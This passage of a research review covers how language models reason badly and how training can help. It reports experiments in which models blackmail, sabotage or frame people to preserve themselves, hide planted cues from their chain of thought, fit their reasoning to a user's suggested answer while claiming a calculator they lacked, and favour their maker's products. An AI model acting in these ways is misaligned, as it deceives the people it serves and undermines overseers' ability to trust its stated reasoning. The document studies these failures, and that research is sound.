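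On their account, this kind of management involves noticing when information is missing and getting it, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking that the result isn't absurd or disastrous. The cardiologist who consults her junior colleague does the first of these when she recognises what she doesn't know and looks for someone who does. She then has to consider whether the colleague's knowledge applies to this case, and defer to it if it does. Another of their examples is a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost and asks what went wrong. This is a way of considering the opposite, and a developer could easily write it into a model's instructions.

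Training a model to reflect well is harder, because developers usually reward its answer and not how it got there. Johnson and colleagues note that an answer may please a human judge "for the wrong reasons". They suggest first training a model to recognise when a situation calls for, for example, intellectual humility, and then to act accordingly. Alternatively, developers could train the answer and the model's explanation of its strategy together.

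To test the result, they would adapt the dilemmas that psychologists use to study wise reasoning in people. The scenarios would be new and detailed, with no single correct answer. Human raters would grade the reasoning against criteria fixed in advance, and other models could take over the grading if their scores agreed with the human raters' scores. Some dilemmas should involve the model itself, such as whether to carry out a morally questionable request.

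A weakness of this method is that a model could learn to get higher ratings by writing that it may be mistaken and that others see things differently, then give the answer it would have given anyway. A better test would check whether the humility changes the model's behavior. A model that says it is unsure should ask for information more often when it is missing than when it isn't.

Johnson and colleagues also list ways to build in reflection, such as making a model reconsider or seek outside verification whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This should catch errors the model is unsure about, but not a biased answer that it gives with 95 per cent confidence. A separate auditor that examines every answer would avoid this problem if it didn't share the bias.

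Their hope that wise AI would also be well-meaning has weaker support. They observe that people who manage their thinking well tend to be more cooperative and to care more about the common good, and suggest that the same may be true of wise AI. But this is also a correlation among people, and applying it to machines is no safer than applying the one between intelligence and rationality.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

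Developers can also try to make reflection part of a model's character, so that it doesn't depend on an instruction each time. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can protect itself or reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22 per cent of trials. The researchers then gave copies of it different further training:

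| Further training | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| About 10,000 examples of refusing in similar dilemmas | 15 |
| Similar refusals that also reason about ethics and values | About 3 |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1 |
| The same kind of advice, without a final revision | 19 |

Examples of good behaviour helped little by themselves, even though their dilemmas closely resembled the test. Most of the improvement came from adding the reasons. The advice worked at least as well with far less text, and it resembled the test much less, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only advised.

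The last row of the table is the best evidence here for a particular form of self-criticism. To produce the training examples, Claude drafted a piece of advice and then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it intends and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to them. Leaving out the rewriting step removed nearly all the benefit. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from revising the draft or from consulting the constitution. But Claude had a written standard to compare its draft with, which a general instruction to "check your work" doesn't provide.

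Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well also improved models' behaviour in situations the training did not cover. In one experiment, it cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Some results from Kutasov and colleagues point to limits. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misconduct but didn't improve behaviour in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on playing a familiar character. The tests also measure only conduct, so a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer may still be misled by an irrelevant number.

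Two further studies found that training can affect behaviour beyond the cases it covers. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models read different documents about their intended values and then received identical training on how to behave. They generalised to different values, so examples alone evidently don't determine which lesson a model learns. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Reducing sycophancy would improve a model's judgment. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models.

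The overall record seems to be worse than these successes suggest. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, judges that training of this kind often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character have frequently changed its behaviour in a narrow set of situations and little else. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, which show that broad improvement is possible but not that it is usual, because they tried many sets of examples and singled out the methods that worked best, mostly on older models.

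Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model does more of its thinking this way, instructions about what to write down may affect less of it.

### Reflection that has something specific to do

There is strong evidence that reasoning at length helps where each step can be checked, as in mathematics and logic. There is little sign that more of it reduces biases in open-ended decisions. Telling a model to be rational, as Bini and colleagues did, helped only slightly. Results are more promising when the model is given a specific task for its reflection, such as restating the numbers, working out an answer before looking at the options, or revising a draft against a written standard. Only the last of these has produced a large effect that carried over to unfamiliar situations, and that effect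 was on ethical conduct.

Developers could use existing kinds of models to test whether this would also work for bias. They could have a model assess studies on disputed questions, then revise each assessment after checking whether it would have accepted the same methods if the result had been the opposite. They could train the model on the revised assessments and test it on topics left out of the training, reversing each study's results in half the trials. If the training worked, the model would rate a study the same whichever way the result came out, while still giving badly designed studies lower ratings.

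## Experiments that give a model a side, a self or a prior commitment

On Kahan's account, people misread evidence about guns because accepting an unwelcome result could cost them the trust of their friends. A language model has no friends, and usually nothing happens to it after it answers. But something else could play the part that identity plays in people, and there are several candidates:

| Possible stake | Where it sits | What would remove it |
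|---|---|---|
| An assigned persona, such as a left-leaning voter | The prompt | Deleting a line of the prompt |
| A self-concept, such as being ChatGPT | Training, and usually the prompt as well | Telling the model it is something else, at least in part |
| An earlier answer | The conversation | Hiding the answer or starting a new conversation |
| A goal acquired in training | The strengths of the network's connections | Further training, if anything |

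A trained goal would be most like a human stake because it remains after the conversation ends. It might also distort the reasons a model gives for its answers. The other three are easier to study because researchers can add or remove them by editing text.

### Having a stake and imitating someone who has one

A person has a stake in a conclusion if she would lose something by giving it up. An actor playing her can say the same lines with nothing to lose. If a model is only imitating a partisan, its bias should disappear when it is no longer prompted to play one, and reverse when it is prompted to play a partisan of the other side. If the model has a stake of its own, that stake should affect its answers even when nobody has mentioned it, and should keep affecting them when the model is given a different role.

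The line between the two may be less sharp in people than this suggests. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a participant in Kahan's experiment as completing a pattern. Her reasoning starts from her political identity, each step has to fit what came before, and she concludes that the data support gun control. A language model could complete the same pattern. But the theory describes how reasoning goes wrong once identity has entered it, and the participant, unlike the model, has friends who might object if she concluded otherwise.

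### Playing a partisan

Models readily imitate flawed reasoning. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) prompted models with different personality traits and adjusted how much each personality counted. The models' answers to reasoning problems then came closer to the full spread of people's answers, including the mistakes.

A persona can make a model worse even at subjects in which the character has no stake. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave 19 personas to models of the time and tested them on 24 sets of questions. When ChatGPT-3.5 played a religious person, its accuracy on college chemistry was 69 per cent lower than when it played "a human". Religious people have no stake in the answers to chemistry questions, so the model was acting out a stereotype. An experiment that gives a model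 a political persona therefore can't treat lower accuracy as a sign of motivated reasoning. It has to compare performance on welcome and unwelcome evidence, as Kahan's did.

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) told six small open models to answer as a typical, a left-leaning or a right-leaning social media user. The models rated how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half the tweets contained a persuasion technique, such as a slogan, name-calling or an appeal to fear.

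| Persona | Tweets without a persuasion technique | Tweets with one |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The two partisan personas differed by less than 0.1 points on the plain tweets and by a full point on the persuasive ones. On passages from news articles, the difference grew only from 0.24 for plain passages to 0.52 for persuasive ones. The persuasive tweets were not rewrites of the plain ones, so the personas may have disagreed about the positions they argued for rather than their persuasive style. The ratings also have no right answer, and a model that predicts right-leaning users will endorse a slogan may be correct about them.

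In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave models politically extreme personas and had them identify harmful content. The personas hardly changed overall accuracy, but they changed which content the models labelled harmful. In larger models, personas with the same ideology agreed more with each other, and personas with opposing ideologies differed more. Larger models may simply be better at playing a part, which would explain the result without assuming that partisanship grows with capability.

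*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) reports that small models with political personas kept to their ideology more closely, and produced more extreme content, when they had to respond to counter-arguments. People sometimes also hold their views more firmly when they feel attacked. For a model, a counter-argument is also a strong cue that the text is a debate, in which the next speaker usually argues back.

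### Political pressure without a persona

Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) reported human-like motivated reasoning in models assigned personas, including ones based on political affiliation. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) cite that study and ask whether the pressures that produce motivated reasoning in people would affect a model with no persona.

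Pate and colleagues repeated four political studies on ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law. Their opinions moved toward their party's position when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards, but not when they expected to have to justify their opinion of the law. Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and questions, and checked whether the models' average answers varied across the conditions in the same way as people's had.

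Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares conditions two at a time. If a model orders three-quarters of the pairs as people do and the rest the opposite way, tau is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The usable results ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and only three of the 22 were significantly above zero. They found no strong positive correlation for any model and concluded that the models do not mimic human motivated reasoning.

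They call the models "base" models, which usually means models with only pretraining, but these were ordinary chat models without a persona. The study therefore can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Many of the models were small or cut-down versions, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

Refusals also removed much of the data. Ten models and four studies should have given 40 correlations, but Pate and colleagues dropped a model from a study if more than a tenth of its answers were missing in any condition, which left 22. They excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four studies and four of the five reasoning models from at least two. The refusals often depended on the experimental condition. Declining to give an opinion when a text mentions party conflict is a reaction to the conflict, but the correlations don't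 include it.

The correlations are also a little stronger than they look, because tau tends to be smaller than the more familiar r. If the scores follow bell curves, GPT-4o mini's tau of 0.53 in the energy study corresponds to an r of about 0.74 (the sine of 0.53 × 90 degrees). But its tau was −0.26 in a study of oil drilling and immigration, so it did not follow the human pattern consistently.

A more basic difficulty is that the human effect depends on having a party. Someone told to justify being a Democrat is reminded of a loyalty she already has, but a chat model given the same instruction may have no such loyalty. The weak correlations are consistent with models having no identity to defend. They are also consistent with models being biased in some way that people aren't, so they don't show that the models were impartial.

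Two of the studies also had people rate the arguments for and against a policy. People's average opinions closely followed their ratings (tau of 0.79 and 0.90), while the models' opinions followed their own ratings less closely. Pate and colleagues consider this a weakness in the models. But people's opinions would also match their ratings if they rated arguments highly because they already liked the conclusions, so part of the human consistency may be motivated reasoning.

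### A preference for whatever name the model is given

People tend to favour themselves and whatever belongs to them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested eight models for the same tendency, using about 41,000 queries. In their main test, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of two names beside each. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o put its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones in at least 90 per cent of cases.

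When the researchers reached GPT-4o through the interface for programmers, the preference vanished. That interface does not automatically tell the model what it is, as the website apparently does. So they added a line to the prompt that gave the model its real name or a rival's:

| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Pairings that favoured GPT over Gemini (%) | Pairings that favoured GPT over Claude (%) |
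|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94.3 | 91.2 |
| That it was the rival | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also changed sides when told it was Claude, but became roughly neutral when told it was ChatGPT. Both models even favoured an invented system, Kingo, when the prompt gave them that name.

The effect also appeared in advice. GPT-4o rated the safety of medical chatbots on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave 4.77 to a chatbot powered by GPT and 4.61 to one powered by Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12. The models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned name in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which also covered job candidates and security software. The differences were often under a quarter of a point, so they would matter mainly when the options are otherwise close.

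Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were neither reacting to the mere mention of a name nor playing a role. Their evidence against the first explanation is good, because "You are not ChatGPT" also mentions ChatGPT, yet it often pushed the models toward the other name. Their evidence against role-playing includes the finding that telling the models to be neutral and unbiased made almost no difference. But Gupta and colleagues found that telling ChatGPT-3.5 to avoid stereotypes also barely helped, and that model was certainly playing an assigned role. A bias that persists despite such an instruction could therefore still come from the role. The models also associated words such as "me" with good words when the prompt gave them no identity, which is better evidence against role-playing.

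The researchers suggest that future models might favor their own operation when they do their work. The reversal is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. GPT-4o recommended its competitor's product because one line of text identified GPT-4o as Gemini, and a system protecting its own operation would not do that. But in ordinary use the prompt often gives a model its true name, so a company that asks a chatbot to compare AI suppliers could get advice tilted toward the chatbot's maker, whether or not the model has any stake in the outcome.

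### Essays about Putin

People who write an essay against their own opinion often move toward the view they defended, especially if they feel they chose to write it. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or on an unrelated topic, and then rate him. They told it to ignore the essay and draw on its broad knowledge of Putin and the world.

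GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the position of the essay it had written. In the larger of two experiments, with 900 conversations, some prompts ordered a favourable or hostile essay, while others said that the model could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. The average ratings after favourable and hostile essays were 1.76 standard deviations apart when the essay was ordered, and 2.32 apart when the model supposedly had a choice. Another model graded the essays, and differences in quality did not explain the effect of choice. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self, but they did not claim that it is conscious.

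But about three-quarters of the gap (1.76/2.32) appeared even when the model had no choice, and people who have no choice usually change their views little. Lehr and colleagues accept that part of the effect may come simply from the favourable or hostile text earlier in the conversation, since a model predicts new text from the text before it. Offering a choice also changed the wording of the prompt, and models are sensitive to wording in many ways unrelated to a self.

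Cummins and colleagues made this objection in a commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that a favourable or hostile essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. Dissonance should depend on authorship, because people don't need to reconcile their opinions with a stranger's essay. In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr and colleagues (2025) answered that they had only ever claimed that the model mimics dissonance, and presented new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence.

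Even if the choice effect is real, the experiment is weak evidence that the model has a stake in one side. But it does show that asking a model to argue for one side can change the opinion it gives a moment later, so it is better to ask for a persuasive essay and an honest assessment in separate conversations.

### Sticking to an earlier answer

Earlier studies found that people judge an argument more strictly when they think it is someone else's. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using answers instead of arguments.

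In the main experiment, Google's small open model Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 per cent. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it or was blank. Gemma's first answer stayed visible in half the conditions and was replaced by "xx" in the other half. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed, these rates rose to 39.2 and 85.0 per cent.

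Some of this difference is ordinary inconsistency. A model that is unsure of a latitude will sometimes pick the other option when it starts afresh, and seeing its first answer prevents that. But seeing the answer also made Gemma overconfident, by 21 percentage points on average, even when it received no advice and so had no new information. When the answer was hidden, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy.

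In another experiment, Gemma had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers sometimes displayed the wrong number as its earlier answer. Gemma changed those wrong answers 74.5 per cent of the time, but changed its real, correct answers only 8.8 per cent of the time, so it was not just copying what was displayed.

The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its answer in 33.2 per cent of cases with the answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden. Only seeing its own first answer made Gemma less likely to change, even though that answer came from the same knowledge it would use to answer again and so added no evidence. Another model's answer should have had more influence, because it might have added some.

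*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes related findings by Zhuang and colleagues, in which models invented details that favoured the options they had chosen and gave biased ratings of neutral features.

Gemma gave criticism far too much weight, whereas a person protecting her identity would also play it down. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63 per cent (0.8 × 0.3, divided by 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. A shift that large would lower the confidence in this example to about 37 per cent, and the model would switch answers. The ratio for agreeing advice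 was 1.1, which is close to correct.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, as it does in sycophancy. Gemma and GPT-4o both stuck too firmly to their own answers but were also too easily swayed by disagreement. Identity protection would explain only the first tendency.

### Commitments the model never made

A model will also defend an answer it never gave. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. They first measured each model's view on a seven-point scale. Then they planted a different position in the prompt, describing it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI, and recorded how often the model came to prefer it:

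| Model | Labelled as its own answer (%) | Labelled as the user's (%) | Labelled as another AI's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 61 |

Most of the effect came from the word "your". In a smaller test, GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 80.6 per cent of trials when the prompt began "Note that your previous answer was", but in 10.8 per cent when it left out both "note that" and "your".

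The effect was much weaker in the five models that Wang and Koch class as newer. These models adopted a position labelled as their own in 12 to 42 per cent of trials, and the label "another AI" lowered the rate by only 5 to 27 percentage points. GPT-5.4 was the least affected. Newer models in this sample also tend to be more capable, so the study doesn't show whether capability or some change in training weakened the effect. It gives no sign that capability makes models more attached to positions labelled as their own.

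Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original view. Seven of the eight models kept the planted position in 26 to 47 per cent of the trials where they had adopted it, and Qwen2.5 kept it in 86 per cent. The second prompt was a separate request that repeated the planted position, so the models had no memory of adopting it and were responding to the same suggestion again, now with an argument against it. This weakens the comparison Wang and Koch make with human commitment.

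Identity-protective reasoning is supposed to protect a person's standing in a group, and Wang and Koch's last experiment comes closest to that situation. A model gave its view and was then given the views of three other copies of itself. When all three disagreed with it, two less capable models ended up giving their first answer a probability below one half in 91.5 per cent of trials, compared with 41.5 per cent for five more capable ones. However, the copies could not exclude the model or remember that it had disagreed, so the models that gave way were not protecting their standing.

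### Stakes that outlast a conversation

The claim that models lack identity stakes is correct in that no model in these experiments could lose anything by giving an unwelcome answer, and none had a reputation to maintain between conversations. The claim is less useful for predicting how models will reason, because a few words were enough to produce some of the behaviour that stakes produce in people. A name made GPT-4o favour a company's products, and the word "your" made it defend an opinion it had never held.

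Biases that depend on a few words are also easier to remove than human loyalties. A developer can hide a model's first answer or have a fresh copy review the work under another name, whereas nobody can make a politician forget her party before she reads a report. These measures should help with a bias caused by the label, but would not help with one that the model acquired in training and brings to every conversation.

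Agents that work on one project for days or weeks are harder to predict, because none of these experiments went beyond a few exchanges. Wang and Koch do cite Geng and colleagues (2025), who found that models' beliefs shift as text accumulates. A long-running agent usually needs a record of what it has done, and it may read the words "my plan" each time it consults that record. Even if each reading had only a small effect, the agent could come to behave as if it were committed to the plan. It might also face real consequences if the plan fails, such as being replaced by its operator.

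Researchers could test this by interrupting agents halfway through a project with good evidence that their plan will fail. The record would credit the plan to the agent itself in half the cases and to a predecessor in the rest. If agents abandoned the plan less often when it was credited to them, the label would be affecting their judgment. The researchers could then tell some agents that they will be replaced if the plan fails. If those agents were slower to abandon it, even when the record credited it to a predecessor, the prospect of a loss would be distorting their judgment, which is much closer to what Kahan describes in people.

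## After-the-fact justification in models' stated reasoning

A goal acquired in training could distort the reasons a model gives as well as its answers. Checking for this means comparing the stated reasons with whatever produced the answer, and the two can differ in more than one way.

Suppose a manager hires the applicant she interviewed last because she remembers him best, but explains that he has the most experience. Her explanation omits the real cause. Another manager decides in the first minute of an interview and spends the rest of the hour collecting reasons. His decision may be good and his reasons may all be true, but he found them after he had decided. Unlike them, a colleague engages in motivated reasoning when she excuses a poor reference for a friend's son and holds the other applicants' references against them because she wants him to get the job.

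If someone wrote in her notes that she wanted a candidate to get a job and needed a way to explain his reference, the notes would accurately record motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025) make the same point about language models in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, but a faithful chain of thought can still be one-sided.

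Settling on an answer before reasoning is not necessarily a fault either. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such an answer a "pre-committed answer". For example, a model can correctly name the capital of France and then explain its answer. But a reader would be wrong to treat the explanation as a check on the answer if the reasoning could not have changed it.

### People who explain choices they did not make

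People also give reasons that cannot be the real ones. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that people preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and many described differences in quality that did not exist. *Stranger than Fiction* treats this as confabulation, which means answering a question one cannot answer, without intending to deceive.

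In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants reported only 13 per cent of the swaps, and in most of the other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who were comparing chatbot replies, and they did not report 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. Some of them probably noticed and said nothing, since 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

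Despite such results, people sometimes do know why they chose something. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared people's accounts of how they chose between options such as homes with the process inferred from their choices, and found that accuracy varied a lot but was often high. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confabulation to decisions that had only weak support in the person's mind, and a choice between identical stockings is an extreme case.

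Wu also told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but some did so only by looking up their earlier explanation in the conversation. When Wu had the models state their first choice without reasons, the share of false reports that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5 per cent to 51.7 per cent, while six other models still objected almost every time.

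### Planting a cue and looking for it in the reasoning

The swapped photographs work as a test because the experimenter knows what the person really chose. Researchers get similar knowledge about a model by planting a cause themselves. The numbers in this example are invented:

1. Ask a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask the same questions again, each with a cue toward one wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
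3. Find the questions on which the model switched to that option. Say there are 200.
4. Read the chain of thought for those 200 answers and count how many give the cue as a reason. Say 50 do.

The model disclosed the cue in 25 per cent of the cases where it apparently mattered (50/200). Some of these switches may have happened by chance, though. If the model would have switched to the same wrong options 20 times without the cue, only 180 switches were due to the cue, and the disclosure rate is 28 per cent (50/180).

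Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method of testing models with planted cues to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a suggested answer could sway models whose reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cue 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

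Young then gave the same kinds of cue to 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The five cues that consisted of text changed about a third of the answers (10,276 of 29,880). Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue openly:

| Cue toward a wrong option | Answers that switched to it | Reasoning that disclosed the cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
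| The model supposedly chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor supposedly believes it | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| An automatic grader supposedly expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone supposedly took it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 |

The lowest figure, 35.5%, may be too low. Young's sixth cue only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, yet it produced 186 switches, many of which could be due to chance. If chance also produced 186 of the 650 switches in the first row, the models disclosed that row's cue in about half of the remaining switches (0.355 × 650 / 464).

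The figures also depend on what counts as disclosure. Under Young's second scoring method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor said", the models disclosed the professor's opinion 97.3 per cent of the time. So the models apparently mentioned the professor in nearly every case, but in almost half of those cases they did not present his opinion as the basis for their answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws a similar distinction for people, who may accurately describe what they considered and still be wrong about why they reached their conclusion.

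Results from different studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8 per cent of the cues in Young's experiment, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a different judge and possible updates to the model all contributed to the difference.

All of Young's cues pointed to wrong answers, and models may be less open about cues that help them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A student who has seen the right answer at the back of the book can work out a valid proof of it, but the proof gives the teacher a false idea of what the student could have done alone.

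People who read only a model's final reply learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the cue about 87.5 per cent of the time and the final reply about 28.6 per cent. This gap is weak evidence for Young's view that the models suppress what they have acknowledged in their reasoning, because final replies are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* argues that a chain of thought is better understood as a scratchpad than as a model's account of its own reasoning. METR, which evaluates AI models, expects models to use the scratchpad for tasks that need planning or a long memory. A model doesn't need it to copy an answer that the prompt attributes to a professor. So when a model copies the answer without mentioning the professor, that is poor evidence that its written steps are also unused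 on problems it couldn't solve without them.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

Planted cues are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for justifications that appear without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Answering "yes" to both or "no" to both is a contradiction.

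In one pair, the places were the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. In one of those answers, its stated reason was that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, which would also have ruled out its reasoning about the first question.

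Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as a failure only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, and if its errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that type of question. GPT-4o mini failed on 13.49 per cent of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed a short amount of reasoning, failed on only two pairs.

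Post-hoc rationalization would explain these contradictions if the model leans toward "no" because of how the question is phrased, then finds an argument for it. But rewording a question may also change which facts the model recalls. If it recalls the wrong release date for a film and bases its answer on that date, its stated reasoning is mistaken but faithful.

The typical model changed its facts but not its argument in about 52 per cent of the contradictory pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models select facts to suit the answer, because they often cite the correct value in one version and a false one in the other. But the researchers selected pairs in which the model did well on one version and badly on the other, which makes that pattern likely. The 18 per cent of pairs in which the model kept its facts and changed its argument are better evidence of after-the-fact justification.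 The researchers also found that some of the bias was detectable inside the model before it began to reason.

The same study found unsupported claims in answers to hard mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, had to find every whole number *n* for which an equation has a solution. It tried one example for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upward. The conclusion was correct, but the answer contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the model identified the step as invalid.

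A chain of thought can also mislead without giving a false reason. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unplanted cases in which the reasoning omits an important part of the decision, so nobody could have predicted the model's action from reading it.

### Evidence from inside the model

Comparing a model's answers can show that its stated reason is incomplete, but not how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced this directly in one small case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), they identified patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent particular ideas or operations, and followed how each affected the next.

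The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine internally. The user said that he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model divided the user's 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would make the next step give 4. It then wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine itself.

The researchers checked this by weakening the internal patterns for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", which made the model less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new number. When asked for the square root of 0.64, which it could work out, it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. When the user suggested no answer for the cosine, the model apparently guessed but claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

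In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of rationalization in three small models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B). They used thousands of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science), AQuA (algebra) and CommonsenseQA. They added cues, as in the hint experiments, and kept mostly answers whose reasoning did not mention the cue. Then they trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would switch to the option the cue suggested.

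The probe read the model's activity before the model wrote any reasoning. Its AUC was between 65 and 82 per cent. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model went on to switch than to a random case where it did not. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

A simpler task was to identify, among answers that matched the cue, the ones that the cue had changed. Here the early probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the entire chain of thought. A probe that read the internal activity after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

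In one test with Qwen, a probe's accuracy at identifying the option suggested by the cue was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, near chance in the middle and 95 per cent at the end. The suggestion seems to become active again as the model approaches its answer, even when the written reasoning never mentions it.

These results are evidence that something about the outcome is often settled early, but the probe could be detecting something other than a fixed answer. A model that is uncertain of the answer is more likely to follow any suggestion, so a probe that detected only uncertainty would predict switching fairly well, even if the model had not yet settled on an option. One of the three cues also makes rationalization hard to distinguish from obedience, because it inserted an answer into the conversation as the model's own and included an instruction to explain the reasoning behind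 it.

### What "motivated" would have to mean

Mirtaheri and Belkin call a model's reasoning motivated whenever the model switches to a suggested option. This definition also covers reasonable deference, such as a student taking a professor's advice.

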